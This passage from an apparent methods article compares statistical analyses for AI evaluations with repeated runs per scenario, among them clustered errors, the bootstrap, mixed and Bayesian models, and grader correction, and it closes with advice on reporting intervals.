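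The p-value was 0.024 for the pooled neurons and 0.12 for the nine averages. A mixed-effects model, which accounts for how many neurons each mouse supplied, gave 0.18, and a Bayesian version gave an equivalent of 0.20. Choosing among the three valid analyses affected the result much less than choosing to pool.

**Clustered standard errors** require no assumption about how scores within a scenario are related, but they are too small when there are few clusters. This is why their interval in the table is narrower than the one from averaging, although both use the same eight scenarios.

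**The cluster bootstrap** here resamples the eight scenarios, each with all ten of its runs. It is useful for results with no simple formula, such as METR's time horizons. The software library *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) runs this bootstrap from an ordinary table of results.

The bootstrap also fails with few scenarios, because it can only resample the ones that were tested. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* simulated many kinds of interval for small evaluations and found that bootstrap intervals were almost always overconfident below 100 items. The simulations used one score per item, but the problem also applies to eight scenario averages, since each average is treated as a single score. The paper's software prints no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

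**A mixed-effects model** estimates the variance at each level together with the average. Here it estimates a variance of 0.108 between scenarios and 0.117 between runs, so the intraclass correlation is 0.48. When every scenario has the same number of runs, its interval matches the one from averaging, but it can also handle unequal numbers of runs, several evaluated models, and graders or templates that apply to every scenario.

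The analyst has to specify the levels of a mixed model correctly. When Mandujano Reyes compared six language models on MMLU-Pro, his first mixed model included a term for the subject but not for the individual question. The standard error of the difference between two language models was 1.57 points, even though they had answered the same questions. Adding the question term reduced it to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from a paired test. He suggests comparing a mixed model's standard errors with clustered standard errors, because a difference between them can indicate that some clusters are much more tightly correlated than others.

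**A hierarchical Bayesian model** starts from a prior, a distribution of what the analyst considers plausible before seeing the data. The example uses the beta-binomial model that Kaur recommends, with a prior that makes all average rates equally likely and allows for a wide range of differences between scenarios. The resulting interval always stays between 0 and 100%.

With eight scenarios, the prior noticeably affects the interval. If the analyst assumed an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the interval would narrow to roughly 56% to 84%, even though the data suggest a value near 0.5.

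If the agent had been honest in all 80 runs, then averaging, clustered standard errors and the bootstrap would all give a zero-width interval, and a standard mixed-effects model would have no variation to fit. A Bayesian model would still give a usable upper bound on the rate of cheating, but the bound would depend heavily on the prior.

### HiBayES

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of hierarchical Bayesian models from the UK AI Security Institute. The models use partial pooling, which pulls the estimate for each task or subject towards the average of related ones, most strongly where data are scarce. This makes estimates for individual tasks more stable, and Luettgau and colleagues recommend the approach for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points.

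One of their examples covers 11,650 attempts by four models at the 165 tasks in GAIA, about ten per task and setting. On most tasks, a model either always succeeded or always failed. A beta-binomial model fitted these results better than an ordinary binomial model, and they recommend the beta-binomial model for agent evaluations in general.

In another example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 47% in coding and 84% in reasoning, a gap of about 1.8 on the log-odds scale. The prior for the spread between such domains put nearly all its weight below 0.3. Thousands of answers could still give a precise estimate of each domain's score, but two domains provide very little information about how a third would differ, so the prior largely determines the estimate of that difference.

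Luettgau and colleagues also suggest calling two models equivalent when one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule is unsafe because two models can meet it simply through a lack of data. A model tested on five tasks would have an interval wide enough to contain almost any other model's. A better method is to calculate an interval for the difference and check whether it excludes every difference large enough to matter.

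These models also take more work, because the analyst has to choose priors and check that the sampling has settled on a stable answer. The UK AI Security Institute's software for fitting them, *HiBayES*, reads logs from Inspect, the institute's testing tool. The institute intends *HiBayES* for people who have already explored their data and candidate statistical models. For an evaluation with one AI model, one grader and the same number of runs per scenario, analysing each scenario's average is usually enough.

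### When the grader is the problem

None of the six analyses corrects a grader that is wrong in the same way throughout. That takes new data, such as human judgements of a random sample of the answers. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* recommends prediction-powered inference, which in its simplest form is

corrected score = average grader score on all answers + average of (human score − grader score) on the checked answers

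If the grader marks 70% of 1,000 runs as honest, but people score the checked runs 6 points lower on average than the grader did, the corrected score is 64%. The grader's scores still reduce the number of human labels needed. If they explain 40% of the variance in human scores, each human label gives about as much information as 1.5 labels would without a grader. The checked runs have to be a random sample, and the paper's software requires at least 15 of them. The software can't yet combine this correction with repeated runs, so a tester would first need to choose one run per scenario or resample whole scenarios in a custom analysis.

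### What to report with each result

Chandrahas's software prints the difference between two models, its 95% interval, a p-value and the number of items on one line, which is more than most benchmarks report. But a reader can't tell from "n=1319" what the 1,319 items are or whether some of them are related.

A result needs four more pieces of information: the claim, the unit of inference, the count at every level, and the sources of variation that the interval covers. For the invented evaluation of 40 scenarios, with an intraclass correlation of one third, the line could read:

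> This model version was honest in 70% of runs (95% interval 61.5% to 78.5%) on coding scenarios written to our specification. The unit of analysis is the scenario. We used 40 scenarios, each with one wording and 25 runs, and tested one trained model with one grader. The interval covers new scenarios and new runs, but not other graders or retrained models.

If the laboratory compared two prompts, it would also report how it assigned them and whether it interleaved the runs. If it ran the test in one afternoon, it would say so. Publishing the score of every run, labelled by scenario, wording and grader, would let readers recalculate the interval for a different claim.

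The last part of the line can change a reader's conclusion. Messing reanalysed 22,198 trials from Terminal-Bench 2.0, covering 17 models, 89 tasks and six scaffolds. The leaderboard's intervals, which cover only reruns of the same tasks, did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of models adjacent in the ranking. After he included variation between tasks and scaffolds, the intervals overlapped for every pair. Overlap is a crude test, but a reader choosing a model for a different scaffold would want to know which kind of interval the leaderboard shows. Messing recommends treating rerun-only intervals as lower bounds on the uncertainty.

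### The objections of cost and lost power

Good designs can be expensive. Luettgau and colleagues note that a single agent task can use hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens, and experts may need days to write and check a realistic scenario. But several improvements cost almost nothing. A laboratory can shuffle the order of runs, give each scenario a different template, average the runs before calculating an interval, and move calls from repeated runs to existing but unused scenarios. If it still can't afford enough scenarios, it can limit its claim to the ones it tested.

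The other objection is that correct analyses have less power, so they will miss real effects. Suppose a laboratory compares two prompts on 40 scenarios, with 25 runs of each prompt per scenario. The run-to-run variance is 0.15, and the true effect of the new prompt varies between scenarios with a variance of 0.02. An analysis of the 40 differences between prompts, one per scenario, has an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 7.9 points. Treating all 2,000 runs as independent seems to lower the effect detectable at the same power to 5.7 points.

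That extra power isn't real, because the pooled test would find a significant effect about 16% of the time, instead of 5%, if the new prompt had no effect on average across similar scenarios. The laboratory can gain real power by spreading the same 2,000 runs over 200 scenarios, with five runs of each prompt per scenario. The correct analysis could then detect an effect of 5.6 points.

When more scenarios aren't available, the laboratory has to accept the wider interval. A developer that wants to show an update did not make its model less honest should then report the largest decline within the interval.
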